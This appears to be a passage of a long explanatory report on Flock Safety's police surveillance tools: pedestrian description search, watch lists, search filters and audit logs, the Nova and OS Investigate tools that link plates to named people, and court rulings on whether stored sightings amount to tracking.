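Some of the wrong results wouldn't be software errors, because other men in blue shirts and cowboy hats would also fit the description. In a Texas town during rodeo week, there might be hundreds of them. Better software would exclude a man in a baseball cap, but no improvement in matching could distinguish between two men who fit the witness's description equally well.

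An officer probably wouldn't see 1,400 results. If FreeForm shows only the best few dozen, as Bloomberg Law's report suggests, the officer won't see most of the wrong ones. This makes the tool much more usable but hides the problem, since an officer who looks at 36 clips can't tell whether the right man was in the 37th. The 36 clips will also look like good results even when he isn't in the footage, because the software puts the best matches first.

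The search works better when the officer already knows enough to narrow it. If the witness saw the man near a particular park at about noon, the officer could limit the search to ten cameras and two hours. At 500 people per camera per day, spread evenly, the ten cameras would film about 420 people in those two hours. A false match rate of 0.1% would then usually produce no wrong results.

### Watch lists and what officers see

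Computer scientists call a search that keeps running, as a watch list does, a *standing query*. The idea is not new or unique to Flock. *Surveillance Video Querying With A Human-in-the-Loop*, by Stonebraker, Bhargava and colleagues, describes a research system that determines the properties of objects in real time, stores them in a database and supports such queries.

An ordinary search shows police where a pedestrian in a cowboy hat was, but with a watch list they can find out where one is now, while there's still time to send an officer or a drone.

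In September 2026, WIRED reporters reconstructed part of Flock's police interface from code that the company sends to officers' web browsers. According to TechRadar's summary of the findings, officers can search for vehicles by type, color and features, or use a free-form search to look for almost anything that passes through a video frame. They can also mark an area and set up a watch list for it.

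Marking an area is important because a watch list can't rely on ranking as a search can. A search can compare all the candidates and show the best 36. An alert system has to assess each person as they appear, without comparing them to people who come past later, so it needs a cutoff, and everyone who scores above it triggers an alert.

With the invented numbers above, a watch list on all 400 cameras would produce about 200 false alerts a day, or one every seven minutes, and officers would soon ignore them. On ten cameras around a park, it would produce about five a day, which someone could check. A higher cutoff would also reduce false alerts, but the system would miss the suspect more often, for instance when he walks by in poor light or with his back to the camera.

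A description of clothing also goes out of date quickly. An hour after a robbery, the man in the blue shirt is probably still wearing it. By the next morning he has probably changed, and an alert is then much more likely to be about somebody else. Flock Safety promises in a heading to send alerts "when your suspect appears", but the text below it refers only to "potentially relevant matches". The second wording is accurate, because the software looks for a shirt and a hat regardless of who is wearing them.

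TechRadar reports that officers can give feedback on results. Flock may simply want to know when FreeForm gets something wrong so that it can improve later versions. Search systems can also use feedback to change the search in progress, an approach researchers developed for surveillance video well before FreeForm. If an officer marks one clip as correct, such a system can look for others with similar vectors.

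That would change the search from looking for anyone who fits the words "blue shirt and cowboy hat" to looking for people who resemble one particular man, including in details the witness never mentioned, such as his boots or the way his jacket hangs. In effect, the officer's click would start a re-identification. TechRadar's account doesn't indicate that Flock's feedback works this way, and it is at least as likely that the click only sends a rating to the company's engineers.

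The interface also includes an agreement screen and warns officers that the system can make mistakes. The warnings are to Flock's credit, and they fit the company's description of results as leads for someone to review. But they may not help much, because people who use software every day tend to stop reading its warnings, and officers can't learn from a general warning whether to expect one wrong result in ten or nine in ten.

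### What browser code can show

When an officer opens Flock's website, a Flock server sends the browser a program that draws the page. The program contains the buttons, forms, menus and messages, and instructions for sending a search to the server. Anyone who receives the program can read it, although companies usually compress it, which makes it hard to follow. The search runs on Flock's servers, and the browser gets only the results.

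WIRED had used the same approach in August for OS Investigate, a Flock tool in testing that connects vehicle records with police files and identity databases. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reports that the code showed the tool's prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but not the underlying instructions to the AI model or the checks on Flock's servers. The September reconstruction covered a different part of the software but has the same limits, because it also relied on code from a browser.

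The code is good evidence of what Flock's engineers built for officers to see. If it contains a form for setting up a watch list, somebody designed that form, and the warnings are in Flock's own words. Code can be more informative than marketing because the company didn't write it to persuade anyone.

The code is weaker evidence of what happens when police use the tool. Developers often put unfinished features into a program and keep them switched off, or leave old ones in after they stop working, so a form in the code doesn't prove that any department has it. The code also can't show how accurate the results are, how long the servers keep a vector for each person, or whether they compare one pedestrian with another.

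The same caution applies to the finding that free-form queries need a video camera. If the interface doesn't offer people search on plate readers, officers can't run such a search in the normal way, which supports Flock's account. But Flock's servers could still hold searchable information about motorcyclists in plate reader images, even if the interface gives officers no option to search it.

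## What police have searched for, and the limits on people searches

Flock's browser code shows what officers can search for, but only its audit logs record their actual searches. 404 Media analyzed some of these logs in July 2026 and found at least hundreds of police searches for people, some of which mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Flock has rules meant to prevent misuse, but it wrote several of them for license plate searches, and not all of them protect pedestrians.

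### What officers typed

Most of the published searches describe clothing or build. One officer searched for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and another for a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", which would fit nearly everyone on a building site. Jalopnik quotes a search from the same data for a "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair, black shorts with blue and white shoes", which is detailed enough to have come from a witness. It also quotes "male with tattoos", which would be of little use unless the search was limited to a narrow time and place.

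A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* cites another example from 404 Media's article, in which police in Florence, South Carolina, searched 61 cameras for a "person with gun". The search term doesn't describe a particular person and could return people carrying a gun lawfully.

Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. If that number includes plate readers, which Flock says never return people in search results, fewer than that could have found the person.

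### Why the count is a minimum

Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* explains that a police department can download two kinds of search log from Flock's software. One lists searches by the department's own officers. The other lists outside agencies' searches of the department's cameras, with officers' names and plate numbers hidden. Both have columns for the typed description, the stated reason, the number of cameras and the moderation filter's decision.

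Researchers usually get these logs through public records requests, which departments often delay, refuse or answer with parts of the file blacked out. Flock has advised departments to consider redacting search reasons and case numbers and to negotiate a shorter period. The Next Web reports that the organizers of Have I Been Flocked? have sent requests to more than 6,500 agencies, but the site says few governments provide easy access. 404 Media's article includes screenshots from the site, so at least some of the article's data probably came from there.

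The logs have also become harder to get. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that after numerous departments released unredacted files, some with details of millions of plate searches, Flock limited what the public can get through records requests and threatened a website that exposed the problem.

Duplicates could also inflate a count, because a search that reaches 500 agencies' cameras can appear in 500 network logs. Some searches came from Flock rather than the police. 404 Media found that the company ran demonstrations on real cameras under the name "Flock City PD". The account behind the three people searches in Dunwoody's logs also appears to be Flock's. But many departments' logs are missing, so the true number of people searches is probably well above what 404 Media found.

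### Searches about loitering

Before searching, an officer picks a type of offense from a list that includes "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People* (Biddle, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, found more than 1,200 searches in this category in logs from the small town of Plano, Illinois. Police in Illinois, neighboring states and a Georgia town over 600 miles away ran the searches. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) covered the findings for Cybernews a day later, but its subheading mistakenly refers to 1,200 cameras instead of 1,200 searches.

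Many of these were plate searches for particular vehicles. Biddle reports that others concerned people on foot, but the category records only the officer's reason for searching. An officer who gives "suspicious person" as the reason may then enter a plate number. For example, a Tennessee intelligence center searched more than 17,000 cameras over a "suspicious person at planned protest site". There were fewer Condors than that in service in December 2025, so the search almost certainly included plate readers and may well have been for a car.

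The loitering logs are therefore weaker evidence of people searches than 404 Media's logs, which include the descriptions police searched for, but they do show that police can start a search for a minor reason. Police in LaGrange, Georgia, searched more than 15,000 Flock systems because somebody was "lingering at a stop sign around midnight last night". Most of the loitering searches had no case number, which suggests they weren't part of a larger investigation.

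### The case for searching by description

Police often have only a description of the person they are looking for. There is no license plate to search for when a robber flees on foot, or when a child or a person with dementia wanders off. After the Brown University shooting, a tip about a gray Nissan gave investigators a car to look for. If the gunman had come and gone on foot, they might have had only a description of him.

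Officers could watch the footage themselves, but that takes hours, and the delay could be dangerous for a missing person outside in the cold. Description search may even be better for bystanders' privacy in one respect, because an officer who looks through a few dozen clips sees far fewer strangers than one who watches a whole day of video.

Flock's published results don't show how often people searches work. The company told Axios that it aided about 1 million police investigations last year and helped find about 10,000 missing people. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) claims that Flock helped find more than 1,000 missing people in July 2026 alone. None of these figures separates people searches from plate reads, and many of the missing people were probably found because a camera read the plate of the car they were in.

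Neither Flock Safety's FreeForm page nor Langley's announcement describes a case in which police found a suspect or missing person from a description of their clothes. Such cases probably exist, but the search logs have no column for whether a search succeeded.

### Blocked terms

The post *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, April 2026) describes how Flock filters what people type into FreeForm. Slurs, sexual innuendo and people's names return no results. A search that might affect freedom of speech, religion or assembly triggers a warning, and if the officer goes ahead, the system sends the search to a superior for review. These rules apply to all FreeForm searches, including searches for people.

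Thomas is inconsistent about how strict the search filter is. He describes a warning, but then writes that the filter needs to block searches for bumper stickers that show religion or nationality, and that a search for "Japanese flag" shouldn't return results. He says the filter did block a Flock employee's demonstration search for "Star of David". In the Dunwoody logs published by Have I Been Flocked, political searches got only a warning.

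| Search | What the filter did |
| --- | --- |
| "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" | Warned, then let it through |
| "american flag" | Warned, then let it through |
| "vehicle with a Falcons logo" | Allowed it |
| "car with two occupants" | Blocked it |
| "crazy looking car" | Blocked it |
| "yellow backpack", limited to people | Allowed it |

The blocked search for occupants fits Flock's claim that nobody can search plate reader images for people. But the warning matters more for a pedestrian at a protest. If the filter treats a campaign T-shirt like a campaign bumper sticker, an officer can click past the warning and get the results, and a supervisor would learn of the search only afterward.

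Flock's rule on race is less clear. Jalopnik reports that the company denies anyone can search by "race, ethnicity, religion, nationality", yet the logs include the search for a white woman. Thomas's list bans racial slurs but doesn't mention ordinary descriptions of race. Flock's transparency page prohibits "usage based solely on a protected class", and the word "solely" could allow race as one detail among several. Racial terms are also hard to filter because "white" and "black" usually describe clothes in these searches.

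Another commenter on Schneier's blog asked why police should leave out a suspect's skin color if a witness mentioned it, when they wouldn't leave out a car's body style. Including race is reasonable when the police have a detailed description of one person. But a people search also returns people who merely resemble the suspect, and if the description includes race, most of them will be of that race.

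An officer can also get around a filter by rewording the search. If "Muslim woman" is blocked, "woman in a headscarf" might return much the same results. In *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*, van Pelt's more basic objection is that the filter blocks certain searches but doesn't stop Flock from indexing the people those searches would find, and that Flock can change or switch off the filter at any time. The objection is sound, but it applies to any search engine with a list of banned words. The filter still prevents some misuse as long as Flock keeps it on.

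### Reasons and audit logs

Flock also requires officers to give a reason for searching. In the letter *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Colwell wrote that the agencies have had to choose an offense type for any search since December 2025. The logs have the same columns for people searches as for plate searches, so this requirement seems to cover both.

The requirement to give a reason for a search is easy to satisfy, though. Officers have entered "LMAO" and "idk", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO" and "idk"* (2026). The title of Collins (2026), *'I don't remember the case number leave me alone'*, quotes another officer's entry. A Virginia investigation summarized in Stop Flock's *Virginia Police Search Vehicle Surveillance Data 24/7. 'Why?' Isn't Always Clear* examined 200,000 searches and found more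 than 1,800, about 1%, whose only justification was some version of "suspicious", but other officers wrote just "inv" or "T".

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. After the unredacted logs came out, warnings circulated among police about how much they were revealing. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be as Vague as Permissible* describes the resulting advice.

Flock also has filters that check an officer's stated reason for a search. If the reason concerns immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search skips any network that has the filter on. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) describes this as a control on plate readers, so it may not apply to video. According to the post, Flock doesn't log prohibited queries, so an auditor couldn't see who had tried one. This seems to conflict with Thomas's claim that Flock permanently logs every search. Senator Wyden's office, which pressed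 Flock to extend these filters to Oregon, later concluded that they were easy to circumvent.

The audit log is more useful for some searches for people than for plate searches. A supervisor can't learn much from a plate number, but "person with gun" at least shows what the officer was looking for. A description is much less useful for catching an officer who is stalking someone, because an investigator can match a plate to the officer's former wife but can't match "woman in green coat" to her.

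Have I Been Flocked lets drivers look up whether anyone has searched for their plate, but a similar lookup isn't possible for pedestrians because the search log contains a description rather than a name.

Police can also watch a live camera without typing a search. Flock records this in a separate event log, which shows when someone opened a video stream but not when they closed it, so the log can't establish how long anyone watched. According to van Pelt, Dunwoody's event logs show that one Flock vice president opened cameras at a Jewish community center 185 times from January 2025 on. Flock says its employees had the city's permission and that the camera in question was viewed once, during a demonstration.

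### Sharing permissions

Sharing permissions also limit people searches, though how much depends on how freely customers share their video. East Lansing Info's *Thousands of Weekly Searches Tap Into ELPD’s Flock Data* found that outside agencies ran tens of thousands of searches of the Michigan city's Flock data in 30 days. Those figures don't separate people searches from vehicle searches, but they show how widely one department can share its data.

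Customers also make mistakes. The Dunwoody community center's video network had "Do Not Share" in its name, but van Pelt writes that the police department was at one point sharing it with three outside agencies, one of which had permission to view, record and download live video. The sharing ended only after a resident told the police chief.

### The changes of August 13, 2026

Flock announced several new safeguards in August, after months of criticism. They differ a good deal in whether they would help a pedestrian.

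| Change | Who or what it applies to | Does it cover people searches? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven-day default retention | Plate reader data of new police customers | No |
| Evidence Mode, which keeps selected data longer | Plate reader data | No |
| Required case codes | All police searches, with an emergency exception | Yes |
| Required Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searching, and automatic lockouts | All police customers | Probably |
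| Offense filtering for shared cameras | Police customers now, private ones later | Probably |

Flock's description suggests that the seven-day default does not apply to video. Langley calls it an "ALPR data retention period" and says existing customers will keep their current periods. Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026) confirms that only new police customers get the new default. Flock does not promise in either post to delete video sooner. If the woman in the yellow raincoat had driven past a plate reader in a new customer's city, that record would by default be deleted after a week. The video of her walk could remain for 30 days, the longest period in one of Flock's Condor packages.

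Langley chose seven days because police run over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week. Flock hasn't offered to delete video after a week, but the same reasoning would support doing so, with an exception for evidence, if police search for people just as promptly.

Even for plate readers, police departments can still choose a longer retention period. For that reason, the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, called the changes "window dressing". The ACLU is more positive about the shorter period but worries about Evidence Mode. Its *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* warns that if every search preserves the data it touches, police could end up keeping more than before. Langley describes a narrower use, saying detectives will preserve specific data for an active investigation.

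The case code requirement should make it harder to search for someone just for standing around. Most of the loitering searches had no case number, so those officers would have had to find one, make one up or claim an emergency. But the ACLU points out that officers got around earlier requirements by entering "hehehe". They could make up case codes too if nobody checks them, and Langley doesn't mention an automatic check against the department's case files.

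Audit Assistance and the lockouts go further by suspending a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews the searches. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) reports that police customers have until January 1 to adopt the tool. Langley says reviews have already been linked to the arrests of several officers. The ACLU replies that nobody knows whether the tool catches 95% of misuse or 5%, because no independent evaluator has tested it.

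Its performance on people searches is even less certain. Software can easily detect that an officer has looked up the same plate 40 times, but it is much harder to detect that "woman in green coat" and "blonde woman with stroller" are the same target. The Next Web also notes that Flock designed the new controls around searches that a person starts. An officer sets up a watch list once, and it can then send alerts about a description for as long as it stays on.

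Most of these limits don't apply to private customers. Flock's new rules on case codes, Audit Assistance and lockouts apply to police, including when they search video that a business shares with them. A shopping center guard doesn't need a case code to search the center's own cameras for a woman in a green coat.

### State plate reader laws

More than a dozen states have laws on plate readers, but the country has no consistent framework for them, according to Watford, who writes for the news service Stateline. Whether one of these laws covers people searches depends on how it defines the systems it regulates. A law on systems that read license plates applies to Flock's plate readers but not obviously to its Condor cameras, because searching Condor footage for a man in an orange vest doesn't involve a plate. A state with strict limits on plate data could therefore leave people searches to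 local policy, unless it has other rules on police video.

Agencies may not comply even when a law clearly applies. According to Stop Flock's summary, Virginia agencies kept sharing plate data with 800 out-of-state agencies in apparent violation of the state's new law.

### What towns agreed to

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told 404 Media that people search is "a classic bait-and-switch". He argued that towns heard a pitch about stolen cars and missing children, but their police got a tool that can look for a person across many camera networks.

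Flock generally answers criticism like this by saying that customers decide. Langley writes that customers own their data and choose who can access it, and Flock tells private customers, "Your data. Your decisions." Video cameras are also a separate product that a town has to choose to buy. Bowman's charge is unfair to Flock in cases like Berkeley's, where the plate readers were already in place when the decision on video cameras went before the city council.

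Flock can add people search to cameras a city already has by updating the software. Condors bought in 2024 could record people and send alerts about them, but cities could not search the footage for a man in a particular hat until Flock launched FreeForm in 2025. A council that approved the cameras may therefore never have considered the search. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told 404 Media that people haven't caught up with how much more powerful such searches make a camera, even without face recognition.

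A police department that has only plate readers might not need to buy a Flock video camera to search for people. It could use FreeForm to search for people at a nearby shopping center in video that a business shares. The "customer" who chooses to run these searches may be a police chief, and the people at the shopping center have no say in it.

Residents have to know that the search exists before they can object to it. Langley says more than 1,500 agencies have published a transparency portal, where the public can read about a department's policies and searches. The portal for Flock's own administrators lists "People" among the things the system does not detect. That was untrue of the plate reader that hackers took down, and it is plainly untrue of a Condor. If a city with Condors copied that list, a resident who checked the city's portal would conclude that its cameras don't detect pedestrians.

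## How a sighting can be tied to a name

A successful people search gives an officer pictures of somebody but no name. A license plate leads to a name, and Flock's tools Nova and OS Investigate can make that connection and then look for the person's relatives and associates. Pedestrians don't carry plates, so they are much harder to name this way. Flock's trust center claims that the company "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals", but for people in cars that is wrong in the ordinary sense of "identify".

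### Two meanings of "identify"

Flock often seems to use "identify" to mean recognizing someone by their face. BGR quotes the company's assurance that the "ALPR system does not recognize faces or identify people", and nothing made public about the plate readers contradicts this if "identify" has that narrow meaning. Detectives use the word more broadly. If a plate leads them to a car's owner and the owner admits he was driving, they have identified the driver, even if no camera captured his face.

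What counts as tracking people makes little difference for the plate readers, which don't attach names to the cars they photograph. It matters a great deal for Nova and OS Investigate, because both can attach names and the trust center lists no exception for either.

### From a plate to a person

Every state records who registered each vehicle, and police routinely look up plates in those records at traffic stops. They can look up a plate number from a plate reader's image in the same way, so they can find the registrant's name even if the image doesn't contain it.

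That record names the owner, who may not have been driving. In the Brown University case, the plate led police to a rental company, so they had to get the driver's name from another source, such as the rental contract. Parking app data can sometimes identify the driver more reliably, because the account belongs to whoever pays for the parking. Gizmodo's *License Plate Reading Firm Reportedly Building a Surveillance Tool for Cops* reports that data from the parking app ParkMobile links plate numbers to phone numbers, email addresses and sometimes mailing addresses.

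Once police have a name, other records can lead them to more people. Each step can also go wrong.

| Step | Records that can supply it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plate to owner | Vehicle registration | Somebody else was driving |
| Owner to address and phone number | Public records, commercial databases | The entry is old or belongs to a namesake |
| Owner to relatives | Marriage licenses and other public records | The couple separated years ago |
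| Owner to associates | Police reports, gang files, cars seen together | The two people have never met |

Police could do all this before Flock existed, but it took time, so a detective would rarely have done it for a car that just drove past. Software that follows the links in seconds makes it practical to check far more people.

### What Flock planned for Nova

Flock Safety (2025) announced Nova in a February press release. In May, 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* described the plans in more detail, using leaked slides, chat messages and a recording of a company meeting. In the recording, an employee says police will be able to "jump from LPR to person" and then find others linked to that person by marriage or gang affiliation. Flock told 404 Media that some police agencies were already using Nova in an early access program.

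According to one leaked message, there were 20 data sources, and an agency could switch each one on or off. They were to include public records, police databases and information from data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal data). 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* gives marriage licenses as an example of the public records.

The most controversial source was data that hackers had stolen from other companies, including ParkMobile, which was breached in 2021. One employee wrote to colleagues of being "pretty horrified" to hear of it, and asked whether data stolen from Flock should then become standard in everyone else's systems, according to 404 Media's *Flock Decides Not to Use Hacked Data in People Search Tool*. Outsiders have since obtained Flock's own device list and the contents of one of its cameras.

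Flock dropped the idea on May 30, 2025. An executive told staff that investigators had asked for breached data to help with crimes such as child abuse and human trafficking, and that the company had decided against it after a policy review. The same day, Flock Safety's *Correcting the Record* (2025) accused the press of relying on "dubious sources", among them private internal discussions. But the executive's account confirms the most important part of the story, that Flock had seriously considered using the data. It is less clear whether Nova ever contained breached data. The employee wrote as if it did, while the executive described only what Nova could have done.

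Flock's promise is also limited to data it supplies itself. Flock says some agencies were already using breached data from elsewhere, but it doesn't say whether they may bring that data into Nova.

### What Nova supplies, and whether police can buy it

Flock says Nova supplies public records, plate reads and open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from publicly available sources such as websites. Agencies can connect their own case files, dispatch records and jail data, as well as the same kinds of data from other agencies that agree to share.

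Flock defends this by saying that Nova only brings together what an agency "already has access to". This is partly true, since a detective can request a marriage license or phone a colleague in the next county. But being able to get a record is different from having it appear unrequested beside a plate number. Flock also writes in the same post that it will "supply" some of the data, so Nova does more than help an agency search its own files.

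Flock's argument about accountability is stronger. The company says Nova permanently records everything a user does and lets agencies restrict what each user can see. An officer who looks up a former romantic partner in Nova should therefore leave a record that a supervisor can find, whereas a search on a public website might not.

It is unclear whether Flock still sells Nova as a separate product. The waitlist page was still online in August 2026, but by November the address of Nova's product page led to Flock Safety's *FlockOS*, a page about the company's single-screen system. FlockOS can also connect to police case files, so Flock may be merging Nova into it. But the FlockOS page doesn't mention Nova, and a changed web address is weak evidence that Flock has withdrawn a product.

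### OS Investigate

OS Investigate lets an officer search this kind of linked data by asking questions in plain language. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, demonstrated the tool, then called NightShift, at a police chiefs' conference in Denver in 2025. Police1's *Up close*, a Flock-sponsored article, reports that it worked through Nova. Langley's example was a series of armored truck robberies. He said an investigator could search the city's cameras for cars tailing the trucks, check the police files for earlier arrests and notify somebody, "all in under a minute".

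The tool was therefore already publicly known when WIRED wrote about it in August 2026, but WIRED revealed much more about what officers could ask it. Its reporters and a security researcher who uses the name Buchodi rebuilt the interface from code on Flock's login pages, without access to the working tool. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports that they found 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit before submitting.

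According to The Next Web, 19 of the 69 prompts concern patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. An officer gives a place, a period and a type of behavior, and the tool looks for people or vehicles that fit. The count is some guide to what Flock expects officers to ask, but a weaker guide to what they can ask, because they can rewrite any prompt.

One prompt looks for likely witnesses by listing the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood at a certain time of day over the past 14 days. This could save officers a lot of door-knocking after a shooting. However, it finds people who are usually there, and the best witness may have driven through only once. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* points out that the prompt doesn't require a crime. An officer could use it to list the regular visitors to a mosque or a union hall. A department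 with Flock's new seven-day default retention period would have only half the plate data needed for the prompt, but the officer could shorten the search period.

Another prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. A shoplifting crew could match this pattern, but so could a couple shopping for furniture. Gizmodo reports that the tool filters out buses, semi-trucks, trailers and vans owned by businesses. This would remove many delivery drivers, but not couriers who use their own cars, and it concentrates the search on private drivers.

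Officers can also enter a plate and ask which vehicles appeared near it. This could reveal an accomplice in a second car, but it could also link strangers. Two commuters who have never met would produce 50 paired sightings if they passed the same five cameras within a minute of each other on ten workdays. Good software would give less weight to pairs on a busy commuter route, but the recovered code doesn't show whether Flock's does.

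After any of these searches, the tool can reportedly attach a name, address, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a plate. It draws on arrest records, 911 logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Flock's 2025 list of what Nova would supply didn't mention commercial databases by name, though companies that sell identity data often compile it from public records.

One prompt is a request to find people arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them. The names come from police files, so no camera is needed to find these people, and they may not have been convicted. The trust center's claim that Flock cannot identify individuals is hard to reconcile with a product that produces a file on three named people, whatever "identify" means there.

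### Flock's reply and the problem of weak leads

Flock didn't dispute the features WIRED described. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said OS Investigate was in development with a small group of police agencies, was separate from the license plate reader product and might change before a wider release. Lewbel also said the tool helps investigators work across information their agencies can already access, the same defense Flock had given for Nova.

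The first point is a good reason for caution, because some of the 69 prompts may never reach most police departments. The second is true but doesn't support the trust center's claim, which covers Flock as a whole. It also makes the denials about plate readers less reassuring to drivers, because a statement that plate readers don't identify anyone can be true even if a separate Flock product does so afterward.

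Chad Marlow of the ACLU worries that officers could use the tool to look for crimes they have no specific reason to suspect. He argues that asking an AI whether it sees any criminal patterns will produce a different answer from telling it to find some. This is plausible, since language models tend to give answers that fit what a question assumes. Buchodi told WIRED that the tool might be quite useful to investigators but could flag many innocent activities.

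Langley said in Denver that a person can retrace every step NightShift takes, because nobody can tell a court that "the AI said he's a suspect". This would help a defense lawyer challenge a bad lead if the police disclose the steps, but it does less for someone detectives question and never charge. NightShift asks officers for a reason before a search, but Gizmodo reports that the reason apparently can be any length and doesn't have to include specific details.

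### Naming someone on foot

None of this gives the software an obvious way to name the woman in the yellow raincoat. The reporting on Flock doesn't appear to include any case of its software identifying a pedestrian by name. When the 404 Media reporter walked past two Condors in Bakersfield, the reporter supplied the name. The searches for people that 404 Media later found in police logs used descriptions, which can be used to find a person without naming them.

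An officer could still find out her name in several ways. The simplest is to look up a car's plate if a Condor films her getting in, although she may be only a passenger. If the camera films her going into a house, the officer can check public records and police files, which often show who lives at an address. Flock Safety's *Why Public Safety Needs a New Kind of Platform* lists both kinds of record among the sources that Nova brings together. The records might name three or four residents, and the officer could compare their photographs in other records with the video. Flock's denial covers only its own products, and an officer could also save a close-up and run it through another company's face recognition software, if the department has any.

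In all these cases, Flock's software may do most of the searching for the video and the record, but the officer, not the software, decides that the woman in the video is the person in the record.

One reported feature of OS Investigate might narrow that gap. Engadget quotes WIRED as reporting that an officer can mark out part of a map and search it for people using only a description of their appearance. Engadget conflates this feature with the pattern prompts, many of which need no description. The pattern prompts in the published accounts are about vehicles or people already in police files, so they don't show that the tool can analyze how pedestrians move.

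The published accounts don't make clear how the description search works. It probably returns video clips, as FreeForm does, so a search for a yellow raincoat would produce pictures without names. WIRED later reconstructed Flock's interface and also found that officers can mark an area and search video by description, which supports this reading.

Alternatively, the tool may search police records, which often list a person's height, hair color and tattoos. A search for tall men with a neck tattoo who live near the park would return names and home addresses. This would give the officer a short list of people to compare with the man on the video, but it would not identify him. The list could only include people already in the records, so it might leave out the right man and still contain someone who looks like him.

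## Whether separate sightings add up to tracking

Flock's strongest defense against the charge of tracking is that a plate reader records a car at one place and one moment, and a few such records don't amount to following anyone. Critics reply that enough stored records, combined later, make a travel history. Most judges have sided with Flock, but they were deciding whether police need a warrant to use plate readers, not whether plate readers can track a car.

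### The point-in-time argument

The post *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* is Flock Safety's fullest argument that its plate readers cannot track vehicles. Each camera covers only 40 to 70 feet of road. Flock cites an independent analysis that divided time into 30-minute windows and found that the cameras did not capture a vehicle in the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that nobody looks at most of the images before the system deletes them, and that more than 30 courts have found plate readers lawful.

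The claim about coverage is correct. Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 police plate readers and more than nine million feet of road. Even if each camera covered a separate 70 feet, together they would cover about 12,300 feet, or 0.14% of the total. But traffic isn't spread evenly over a city's roads. Norfolk put its cameras at busy intersections, near freeway ramps and on the main routes in and out, so a commuter could easily pass one every day.

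The 30-minute figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A day has 48 half-hours, and most cars are parked for nearly all of them. If cameras recorded a car in three different half-hours every day, 94% of its half-hours would still have no sightings. Flock doesn't say whether the analysis left out parked time.

Flock's point about unseen images is better. Outside the lawsuit, Norfolk police had never searched for the plate of either driver who sued the city, and most drivers are probably in the same position. But police can search past records, so if a driver attracts their attention today, they can find weeks of earlier sightings.

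### What a few sightings a day reveal

The best figures on how much a plate reader network records about one driver come from that lawsuit, which Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington filed against Norfolk in 2024. Experts for both sides examined four and a half months of data from early 2025. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia reports that the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times.

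Those totals work out to about 3.5 and 2.4 photographs a day, while Davis gives an average of two to three full plate reads a day. The city argued that the totals included duplicates taken seconds apart, and the drivers argued that the totals omitted partial reads. Both cars were among the 5% that the system captured most often, so it has fewer records of most people in Norfolk.

On days with more than one sighting, the sightings averaged 3.5 miles apart for one driver and 2.5 miles for the other, with an average of 45 to 50 minutes between them. Driving 3.5 miles across a city might take ten minutes, which leaves more than half an hour in which the driver could have parked, visited somebody and set off again without passing a camera.

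A single day's record therefore shows little, but three weeks' worth can show a pattern. Virginia law limits storage to 21 days in most cases, so at two to three sightings a day, the database would hold about 42 to 63 sightings of each of these cars. If 15 of them show a car near the same freeway ramp just before 8 a.m. on weekdays, an officer can guess when its driver goes to work and where to wait for him. Flock's new seven-day default would leave 14 to 21 sightings, which might still reveal a commute but probably not a monthly appointment.

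How much a sighting reveals also depends on where the camera is. One sighting beside a clinic or a mosque could reveal more about a driver than ten on a freeway, but the record wouldn't show whether the car stopped there or only went past.

The drivers' experts showed that police could use traffic data to model the route a car probably took between two cameras. Davis accepted that this could help reconstruct a trip, but distinguished a modeled route from an observed one. The distinction is fair, but an officer may not need the exact route to learn something private.

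### The legal test

The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches by the government. Police can "search" somebody without touching them, by invading an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that people driving on public roads have no such expectation in their movements from one place to another. Police in that case had followed a single car with a radio beeper, and the justices left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance would be different.

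The Supreme Court dealt with a modern version of the problem in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day, mostly from one 127-day period. The Court held that obtaining the records was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". A phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and the records let police look back at the movements of someone they had not suspected at the time.

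*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) is closer to the case of pedestrians. A contractor's planes filmed about 90% of Baltimore for an estimated 12 hours a day, and the program kept the images for 45 days. Pedestrians and cars appeared only as blurred dots. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Maryland and Virginia, nevertheless ruled by a narrow majority that police needed a warrant to use the footage. An officer could, for instance, trace a dot to a house and find out from other records who lived there.

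The Baltimore plaintiffs objected to a database of everyone's movements, not merely to being in a photograph. The majority agreed that such a database went beyond what people expect when they walk past a security camera. The case shows that police can violate a pedestrian's privacy without facial recognition or even a recognizable picture.

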